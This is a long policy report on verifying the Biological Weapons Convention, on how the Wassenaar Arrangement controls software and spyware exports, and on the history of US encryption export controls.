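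The method also depended on foreign suppliers' records. Iraq later worked on making its own growth media. The Iraq Survey Group found no link between this work and weapons, but domestic production would have left no import records to check.

### The visits to Russia

The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. The immediate purpose was to find out whether Russia had really ended the Soviet programme. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is an account by one of the British inspectors.

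American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three, they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as hardened production buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for munitions-filling lines. But every site could also serve peaceful purposes, and the visitors relied on defectors and satellite images to interpret what they saw. One defector, Alibek, had taken part in earlier visits on the Soviet side and could describe the deception.

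The agreement allowed managed access, in which agreed rules let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. Russia used the rules to narrow the visits. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. Russia defined each site by its legal owner, which put the neighbouring buildings off limits, and offered to open them only if the visitors gave up one of their other sites. Kelly concludes that managed access fails without a high level of cooperation, because visitors suspect whatever the host covers up.

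The process broke down mainly over access to military sites, where Western governments believed the core of the programme lay, and over Russia's account of its past. The Americans and British described their former programmes in confidence. Russia's presentation, in October 1994, fell well short of what they expected. Russia also insisted on reciprocal visits, so an inquiry into Russian conduct became an exchange of allegations, and the three governments could not agree about sites in other countries. By then, Western governments had more pressing business with Moscow. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state and got no reply.

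### The chemical comparison

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, faces a similar dual-use problem. It too relies on a general purpose criterion, but it adds lists of chemicals, with thresholds above which companies must declare their plants. Inspectors use the lists to decide where to go, though whether an activity is illegal still depends on its purpose. The treaty's organisation in The Hague has carried out thousands of routine inspections and verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, a task it finished in 2023.

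Chemical weapons inspection has done less well with what states do not declare. In 2017, inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. The following year, attackers in the English city of Salisbury, whom Britain identified as Russian agents, used a type of nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that member's territory. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever asked for one, not even Britain after Salisbury. An accuser probably fears that inspectors will find nothing, which would embarrass it and appear to clear the suspect. It may also expect the suspect to demand an inspection in return. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but this is hard to show after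 almost thirty years without one.

Dando and Whitby (2025) expect that any real strengthening of the biological treaty will need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the chemical treaty. Copying them would be hard because a useful stock of nerve agent requires tonnes of ingredients that do not multiply, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a vial.

### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

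In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a purely technical standpoint. By September 1993 the experts had assessed 21 possible measures. About half, including declarations, satellite images, surveys of scientific publications and trade data, did not require entering a site. The rest included interviews, audits, inspection of key equipment, sampling, medical examinations of staff and continuous monitoring by instruments.

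The experts assessed whether each measure could separate permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost, and what it might reveal about commercial secrets. They concluded that no measure alone could determine compliance, but that some combinations could make cheating harder to hide. That fits what happened in Iraq, where sampling misled the inspectors in 1991 and trade data later corrected their mistake.

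An Ad Hoc Group open to all members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in January 1995. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. The text would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice, and followed up on unclear declarations. A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation.

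On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no amendment would fix it. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

### The American objections

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A violator could leave a site undeclared, or clean up a declared one before the visitors arrived. Supporters replied that random visits were meant to keep declarations honest, not to decide whether a country was complying. Hiding a site would itself become a violation, which is easier to prove than hostile purpose. Under such rules the Soviet Union would have had to declare many of Biopreparat's institutes or hide them from satellites and defectors.

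The Americans had a point about this particular text, though. UNSCOM had needed four years and unlimited access to expose Iraq's weapons programme, while the protocol offered short visits in which the host decided what the visitors saw. But American negotiators had pressed for some of the limits that weakened it.

The United States also feared for its biodefence work, since a list of the threats a country is studying may show an enemy which ones it cannot yet counter. Supporters pointed out that the declarations would be general and that hosts could withhold sensitive details. Many members already described their defence programmes in the treaty's yearly reports. This didn't reassure officials running secret projects, such as the CIA's copy of a Soviet bomblet.

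Drug companies worried that inspections would expose their strains and production methods, which can be worth more than the plant itself. To test this, Britain and several other countries staged practice inspections at vaccine and pharmaceutical plants in the 1990s. They reported that companies could protect their secrets through managed access while still answering the inspectors' questions. These were friendly exercises, so they are limited evidence of how real inspections would go.

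The trilateral visits were a harder test, because the visitors were Russian. In March 1994 they came to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. According to Kelly, the company, with government advisers present, handled their requests comfortably and showed that it had never done prohibited work. A month earlier the Russians had visited two sites of the American company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks those visits were unlikely to have compromised commercial interests, but they alarmed the American drug industry, and he thinks its reaction contributed to the rejection in 2001. The evidence suggests that companies could protect their secrets, but it comes from few visits, and mostly from governments that favoured inspections.

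The last major objection concerned export controls. Iran and some other members wanted the protocol to loosen the restrictions that supplier states coordinate through the Australia Group, an informal body covering chemical and biological exports. The United States thought the text would weaken those controls. But most other Australia Group governments, which had the same controls to protect, were ready to accept the compromise.

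Supporters' replies to concerns about secrecy made the first objection harder to answer. Letting a host hide more protects its secrets but makes a visit less revealing, which is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. A weapons laboratory with a good cover story would use the same rules as a company protecting its secrets.

### Why a flagged site is probably innocent

A single visit can establish little. Suppose a country has 1,000 biological sites, of which 10 are in violation. Inspectors visit each site once and flag 80% of the sites in violation and 10% of the compliant ones, which would be a good performance by the standards of the inspections in Iraq. They flag 8 sites in violation and 99 of the 990 compliant sites. Of the 107 flagged sites, only 8, or about 7.5%, are in violation.

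The numbers are invented, but the difficulty arises whenever violations are rare. Innocent sites so outnumber violators that even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. In this example, a government that treated every flag as proof would make about twelve false accusations for each correct one. Inspections still help inspectors decide where to look next, because a flag raises the chance of guilt from 1% to 7.5% and a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%.

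Suppose inspectors then apply a second check to the flagged sites, such as an audit of supplies, and then a third, each as accurate as the first and independent of it. The table gives the average number of sites still flagged after each check.

| Checks failed | Guilty sites | Innocent sites | Chance that such a site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| Two | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| Three | 5.1 | 1.0 | 84% |

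A violator is eight times as likely as an innocent site to fail each check, so each failure multiplies the odds of guilt by eight. But inspectors who insisted on three failures would miss almost half the violators, because that many pass at least one of the three checks.

Combining checks works only if they make different mistakes. If odd ventilation makes an innocent plant look suspicious to one team, it will look just as suspicious to a second, whose report will add almost no evidence. Likewise, a cover story that fools one interviewer may fool the next. The growth media were valuable evidence in Iraq partly because suppliers abroad had records that Iraqi officials could not alter.

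They also pointed to the purchase of almost two centuries' worth of hospital supplies in one year, which has few innocent explanations. If a check flagged 80% of violators but only one innocent site in a thousand, a flagged site would be a violator about 89% of the time. The purchase is closer to that kind of evidence than an ambiguous fermenter is.

### The talks since 2022

For two decades after 2001, the treaty's members met but did not negotiate on verification. A review conference in 2022 created the current working group, which, the conference's president Leonardo Bencini later said, "broke a 21-year-old deadlock".

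On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that the US government published no plan to go with it and submitted no working paper to the group's December session.

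Instead, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not mention verification until his final paragraph, and he did not connect it to AI. The officials sidestepped a question about how to establish that such a system worked. The Trench concludes that the speech had no concrete concept behind it.

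Some of these uses may well be practical. Software that compared trade records with declarations could extend the kind of accounting that worked in Iraq. But it would need data that governments are not currently required to provide, and designers would have only a handful of known weapons programmes to test it on. A system that flagged research papers would produce mostly false alarms unless its error rate were extremely low.

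The working group failed to finish its report that December, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. The group scheduled three more one-week sessions for 2026. By February its members agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a further working group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events. They disagreed about what the new group should discuss. The United States wanted to confine it to Articles I and II, which cover the ban and the destruction of stocks. Others wanted it to discuss every provision, including the promise of peaceful scientific cooperation in Article X. Some delegations also objected to the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", arguing that no effective verification system could be voluntary.

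Most of this dispute was over by August. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) recounts that a Dutch diplomat proposed wording based on Article I and the members accepted almost all of it. The plan would commit them only to talks, so the new group would begin in 2027 with many of the questions that VEREX had studied by 1993. Even so, Bencini warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already asking whether a different forum might do better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. That would suit investigations of alleged use, but it would leave the problem of secret production unchanged.

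The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on the 11th. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports.

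## How does the Wassenaar Arrangement control software and technical knowledge?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international agreement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its 42 members agree on lists of sensitive items, including software and technical knowledge, and each member requires its own exporters to get a licence for listed items. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the arrangement does not ban anything. The members include the United States, Russia, India and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members.

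### Shared lists, national decisions

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a stricter system through a committee called CoCom, which restricted sales of strategic technology to communist countries. Any member could block another's request to sell an embargoed item. CoCom's 17 members closed it in March 1994. One aim of replacing it, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, was to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. Russia became one of the new arrangement's 33 founding members in 1996.

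Wassenaar members cannot block one another's sales. The founding rules, reprinted in the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), make each licence "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". But members take all collective decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to the control lists.

The arrangement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it has a small secretariat in Vienna and no inspectors. Instead, members report to one another every six months on their arms exports and on certain dual-use exports and refusals, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* explains. They report refusals to export the more sensitive items individually, within 60 days.

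One member's refusal to approve an export does not bind the other members. Suppose Germany blocks the sale of a sensitive sensor to a company in a non-member country. The rules allow France to undercut Germany by approving an essentially identical sale, but if it does so within three years of the refusal, it has to tell every other member.

Nobody checks whether governments follow the rules. The seller's own government issues the licences and writes the reports. Members keep these reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often one state approves a sale that another has refused.

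Members have not agreed on what they promised. According to a footnote in the 2015 documents, Russia and Ukraine regarded the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help them select goods for control. France took the same position until 2009.

Even so, the lists have become a common standard. Some states outside the arrangement use them, including Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) refers to the lists.

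### What the lists cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) sorts dual-use items into nine categories, including electronics, computers and lasers. Each category has separate headings for equipment, testing and production machinery, materials, software and technology.

Software means one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Technology means specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training, consulting and "working knowledge". Because the definition covers tacit knowledge as well as documents, an engineer who coaches a foreign colleague over the phone may be exporting technology.

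Under a rule called the General Technology Note, the Arrangement controls technology only if it is "required" for a listed item. "Required" technology is the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function that put the item on the list. Technology that meets this test remains controlled even if the recipient wants it for an unlisted product.

The note exempts three kinds of information:

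- Information in the public domain, meaning that someone has made it available with no restrictions on passing it on. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction.
- Basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal.
- The minimum that a patent application needs.

It also exempts the minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that is unlisted or already has a licence.

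A parallel General Software Note exempts public-domain programs and mass-market programs, meaning those that shops or websites sell to anyone and that buyers can install without much help. The mass-market exemption does not cover encryption, which has its own rules.

These exemptions reflect the fact that a licence is pointless once anyone can get the information. They also make a file's legal status depend on its history as well as its content. A company drawing that needs a licence while it is private no longer needs one once it is freely available online. Governments disagree about whether the author needs permission to make it public.

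For software, many entries use a different test, which is whether the program was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that states differ in how strictly they interpret this phrase, so the same program may need a licence in one member state and not in another. General-purpose tools are especially likely to fail both tests and so avoid control. SIPRI expects that most basic machine-learning algorithms have too many uses to count as "required", even where the finished AI model is controlled.

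### One emailed file

Suppose a British engineer wants to email a design file to a customer in Brazil. It describes a computer that works inside oil-drilling equipment at 95°C. Her employer has to answer four questions:

1. Is the computer on the list? One entry covers computers specially designed to operate above 85°C. It exempts those designed for civilian cars, trains and aircraft, but not for oil wells, so this computer is listed.
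2. Is the file technology? An engineering design is technical data, and the customer would need it to build the computer, so it is.
3. Which parts of it are "required"? The circuit layout and materials that let the computer survive the heat are. The drawing of its USB socket is not, since an ordinary computer could use the same socket. The engineer could send that drawing on its own without a licence.
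4. Does an exemption apply? The design is confidential, so it is not in the public domain, and it has a practical aim, so it is not basic research. Installation instructions for a computer the customer had bought under licence would be exempt, but this file would let the customer build new ones.

The file needs a licence. British officials would then consider who the customer is and what they are likely to do with the design.

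The engineer would also need a licence to attach a program that her company had written specially to develop this computer, but not to attach a circuit-design package that anyone can buy online.

A file that fails the test can still be controlled, because members also have "catch-all" rules for unlisted items. These apply, for example, when an exporter knows that a customer wants the item for a chemical weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

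### Policing what customs cannot see

No customs officer will see that email. Governments rely on the sender to apply for a licence, and mostly look for violations afterwards.

In 2006 Wassenaar's members agreed on best practices for intangible transfers of technology. They agreed that national law should define when a spoken or electronic transfer counts as an export. Companies and universities should record what controlled technology they sent under licence, when, and to whom, and let officials inspect the records. The members also agreed that governments should train investigators and monitor organisations they suspect. Later guidelines encourage exporters to put a senior person in charge of compliance, preferably in a unit independent of sales.

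SIPRI notes that enforcement depends on specialised audits, which may use digital forensics to detect and prove violations. For example, an auditor can compare a company's licences with its email logs and file-server records. But audits work best on companies that know they are exporters, and some companies and researchers don't realise that they are. An auditor also can't recover a conversation that nobody recorded, and may have no access to messages on an employee's personal phone. Once a file is abroad, the sender's logs don't show who else has copied it.

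Under American rules, letting a foreign national see controlled technology counts as an export, called a deemed export, even if it happens inside the United States. A university may therefore need a licence before a foreign student joins a project.

In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, under similar rules for military technology. Roth had given a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from a US Air Force drone project and had taken some of the data to China. A university official had warned him that the work was controlled, which helped prosecutors show that the violation was deliberate.

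A case settled in 2021 concerned the export of skills. Three former members of the US military or intelligence agencies agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges that they had provided hacking services to a company in the United Arab Emirates without a licence. A former colleague had described the operation to Reuters two years earlier.

In both cases, people close to the work provided important information, as defectors did about Biopreparat. It's hard to know how many similar transfers go unreported.

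### A control aimed at spyware

The main test of Wassenaar's approach to software began in December 2013, when members adopted controls on tools for breaking into devices and on internet surveillance systems. Britain had proposed the first control and France the second. Their proposals followed discoveries made during the Arab uprisings of 2011. In the headquarters of Egypt's state security service, protesters had found an offer to sell the agency FinFisher, spyware from the British-German company Gamma. Reporters in Libya had found that a French company supplied equipment for monitoring internet traffic.

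The British proposal introduced the term "intrusion software". It means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and software for tracking lost devices, among other tools.

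The control covers systems and software that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. In a spyware product, the customer's control panel and the server that infects phones need a licence. If the control also covered the code running on a victim's phone, victims who travelled abroad with infected phones might have counted as exporters.

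The technology entry caused most of the trouble. Security researchers often prove that a flaw is dangerous by writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get past a device's protections. An exploit can easily meet the definition of intrusion software, and an explanation of how to write one can count as technology for its development. The entry also does not mention the General Technology Note, so on its face it lacks the "required" test that limits most other technology entries.

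A researcher in Boston who privately explained an exploit to a phone maker in Seoul, so that the company could fix its product, might therefore have needed a licence. Posting the same explanation online, where criminals could also read it, would have put it in the public domain and so outside the controls.

### The American draft and the repairs

The EU put the new entries into effect at the end of 2014. In May 2015, the United States published a draft rule that would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that used undisclosed software flaws. The draft also covered penetration-testing tools, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses.

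More than 250 comments arrived, most of them hostile. Google wrote that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because its security engineers work in many countries and, under the deemed export rule, even a discussion in an American office could require a licence. Other commenters warned that researchers would stop reporting flaws to foreign companies, or would report them too late to be useful. That autumn, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with the controls.

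The US government shelved the draft and asked the other members to renegotiate the text. The members could not agree on the main changes in 2016 but agreed on them in December 2017. The 2013 entries had covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, wording that could also describe a defensive product that interacts with malware. The members replaced these words with "command and control". They also exempted ordinary software updates that a system's owner authorises, disclosing vulnerabilities to the people responsible for fixing them, and exchanging information needed to respond to a cyber incident.

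These exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. They now let the Boston researcher explain her exploit to the phone maker, but not to a broker who will sell it to an intelligence agency. Members kept the right to check that a disclosure was genuine.

The United States applied the controls in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to them, with a broad exception that lets companies export these tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries or most government customers in countries that the United States considers a security or proliferation risk. It also excludes any export that the seller has reason to know someone will use to break into systems without the owner's permission. These rules are much closer to the original aim than the 2015 draft because they concentrate on the government customers who buy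 spyware.

### Did it restrain the spyware trade?

The best evidence that the control had some effect comes from Germany, where FinFisher's business had moved. Journalists and human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2019 alleging that the company had sold its spyware to Turkey without a licence. Prosecutors searched its offices in 2020, and the company filed for insolvency in 2022. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with breaking export law, which they could not have done without a licensing requirement.

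Italy's record is more mixed. In 2015 its government gave the spyware company Hacking Team a global licence, which allowed exports to many countries without separate applications. That July, a hacker published the company's emails, which showed dealings with governments such as Sudan's. Italy revoked the global licence in 2016 and required separate approval for each sale outside the EU. The government had been able to examine the company's exports before the leak, but it acted only afterward.

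Refusals seem to have been uncommon. In 2017 a group of European journalists counted 317 approved licences for surveillance technology and 14 refusals in the EU countries that answered their requests. The figures include products other than spyware and leave out sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. Still, the figures don't suggest that officials used the new entries to shut down the trade.

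Israel is not a member of the arrangement but applies the Wassenaar lists in its own law. Its defence ministry could therefore have refused to license exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, but it approved them, and governments used Pegasus against journalists and political opponents. In November 2021 the United States restricted American exports to NSO. Later that month, the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that Israel had cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37. Diplomatic pressure appears to have changed Israeli policy more than the lists did.

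Members have also approved questionable sales. Greece acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed exports of another spyware product, Predator, to Madagascar. Several members are buyers, too. Mexico became one of the heaviest users of Pegasus, and the alleged FinFisher sale was to Turkey. The arrangement's reporting rules cover exports to non-members, so they were not designed to draw attention to sales to members.

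Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or digital forensics tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Fifty-six of them had bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. The count does not show what would have happened without the control, but the market clearly continued to exist under it.

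Defenders of the control say critics expect too much of it. A licensing rule forces a government to make a decision and take responsibility for it. It also gives officials information about the market and prosecutors an offence to charge, as in Germany. On this view, a government that approves a sale to an abusive police force has made a bad decision, and removing the control would only let the company sell without a licence.

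They add that the worst predictions about research did not come true in Europe. The EU already had a general licence for most dual-use exports to close allies such as the United States and Japan, and there seems to be no public record of a European government prosecuting a security researcher under the new entries. Critics can reply that court records would not show whether the controls led researchers to stay silent or sponsors to withdraw from contests.

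The defenders have the better argument for keeping the control, but it works only if governments want to use it. Members have no agreed list of customers to refuse, and no way to object when another member approves a sale to an abusive government.

### Russia and the blocked list

The 2017 repairs needed the consent of every member, including Russia. Unanimous consent has been much harder to get since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to SIPRI, Russia vetoed several additions to the lists, although members could still make smaller updates.

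Members have also lost much of their reason to share information. The lists are supposed to keep sensitive technology from states that might misuse it, and many members now see Russia as the leading example. But Russia is itself a member and receives the same confidential reports as other members. The reports cover exports to non-members, so they leave out licences that members refuse for exports to Russia.

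Like-minded states have adopted the blocked controls on their own. Spain introduced controls on quantum computers and other technologies in 2023, and Britain, France and Canada followed in 2024. That September, the United States added its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. It let exporters send many of these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them too.

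The EU had always based its common list on international agreements. On 15 November 2025 it added items that none of the regimes had agreed on, and gave them their own "500" series of entry numbers. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes the addition of such items as a first. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, the European Commission argued that uniform controls are more effective and put companies on an equal footing.

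The arrangement still works for less contentious items. At their December 2025 meeting, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names only entries that concern physical goods.

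Governments now combine the two systems. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted those changes together with new controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, subject to two months' scrutiny by the Council and the European Parliament (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). Britain announced a similar package (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Notice to exporters 2026/24*, 2026). Ministers laid the regulations before the UK Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December (updated notice reposted by Mr. Sanctions, *Notice to Exporters 2026/24*, 2026). Wassenaar's members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026 and mark the arrangement's 30th anniversary.

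Export controls can work well without Russia when a few friendly countries make the product. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the Netherlands and its allies can control their supply without Russia's agreement. The approach is less promising for software. Programmers in many countries can write spyware, and a buyer refused by one supplier can look for another outside the coalition. Members also still need Russia's consent to correct the shared control list, so if they find another serious flaw in the intrusion-software entries, they may not be able to fix it as they did in 2017.

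## What did export controls on encryption achieve?

From the 1970s to January 2000, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad. It required licences for exports, and for about a decade it asked academics to show it their papers before publication. By the mid-1990s anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it, but most people kept using weak versions because those came with the products they bought.

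### Forty bits and fifty-six

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of ones and zeros, can read it. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. A computer that tests a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. Trying every 128-bit key would take it hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe.

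A government can therefore limit the strength of exported encryption software by capping its key length. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, was bargaining over key length by the mid-1970s. IBM had designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the federal government adopted for its own use in 1977. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), which draws on a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Trying every possible 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard.

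### Asking academics to hold back

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. They worked without access to government secrets, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing or presenting work on cryptography could break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter, and a Senate committee agreed that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if he were convicted, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. That October Hellman presented the work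 of two graduate students to spare them the legal risk, and the government did nothing.

The government did have some legal power over inventions. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two secrecy orders from the US Patent Office. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, and the other covered a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers planned to sell. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he told anyone but federal agents how his device worked. Both orders caused public controversy, and officials lifted them within months.

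The agency could also intervene in research grants, because the National Science Foundation had agreed to show it proposals on cryptography. The NSA did not object to an application from Ronald Rivest of MIT, which was worded too vaguely to cause alarm. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, which became the most widely used public-key system. In 1980 the agency objected to new proposals from Rivest and his co-inventor Leonard Adleman and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that his work would be classified. The foundation told Adleman to report any results that might need classification, negotiated milder terms with MIT, and then funded both projects.

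Inman also sought a law that would restrict cryptography research as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear secrets, but Congress was not interested. He settled for a system of voluntary review recommended by a nine-member group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any changes it wanted and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the result.

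By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two and resolved both cases with the authors. Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was less satisfied because a "blockbuster" paper might still be published. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, worried that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

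The low number of objections doesn't show that review protected much, because authors could choose not to submit their most sensitive work and the central ideas were already public. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. The review system lasted about ten years before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

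### Software as a munition

The government had much firmer powers over products. Encryption was on the US Munitions List with tanks and missiles, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it. The NSA advised on applications. In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on quick approval for products that used either of two ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

Companies responded by making weaker "export" versions of their products. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption in the United States and 40-bit encryption abroad. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two parallel computers. The exported version of Lotus Notes, an office program, had a 64-bit key but sent 24 of those bits with each message in a form that only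 the NSA could read, so the agency had to search only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64.

The US government could do little to stop free encryption software from spreading abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached Europe. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for almost three years but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code (the text programmers write to create a program) as a book, and the government did not restrict exports of printed books. In 1997 European volunteers scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version's code, corrected the scanned text, and rebuilt the program legally.

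The Clinton administration offered companies a way to sell strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced what it called "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications", according to ACM (1994), a report by a computing society. The programme's Clipper chip encrypted phone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's master key, and investigators with legal authority could get both halves.

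For this to work, the phone had to transmit a block of data that identified the chip and carried the key for the call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit code. A user could forge a block that passed after about 65,536 tries on average, which kept the call encrypted but prevented the police from decrypting it. Few people bought the phones, and foreign customers had little reason to want a product whose keys the US government held. The administration kept trying to get companies to store keys for the police. From the end of 1996 it let them export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a system for storing keys within two years.

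### Three lawsuits

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code in the back. Officials said the book needed no licence because of the printed-book exception. When Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, they said it was a munition.

Karn sued. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington held that courts could not review the decision to put the disk on the list. He also held that, even if source code counted as speech, the rule did not violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government was trying to protect its intelligence gathering, not suppress Karn's ideas. An appeals court returned the case after President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, and no court ever gave a final answer.

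Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking). In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, finding that officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. But the appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place.

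Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people value source code mainly for what it makes a computer do. In April 2000 a federal appeals court reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules, without deciding whether the old ones had been lawful.

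The appeals ruling that still stands for the principle that code is speech came in Junger's case, though people often credit Bernstein's. No surviving appeals ruling found the export controls unconstitutional. The lawsuits still put pressure on the government, because it had lost at two levels of court in California and risked a binding defeat.

### The limits of 1998 and their removal

Until December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted mass-market and public-domain encryption software, though the United States applied stricter rules of its own. That month the members, under American pressure, agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. They also lifted controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits and left public-domain software exempt. The 56-bit limit was already out of date, because in July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group,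 had used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in under three days.

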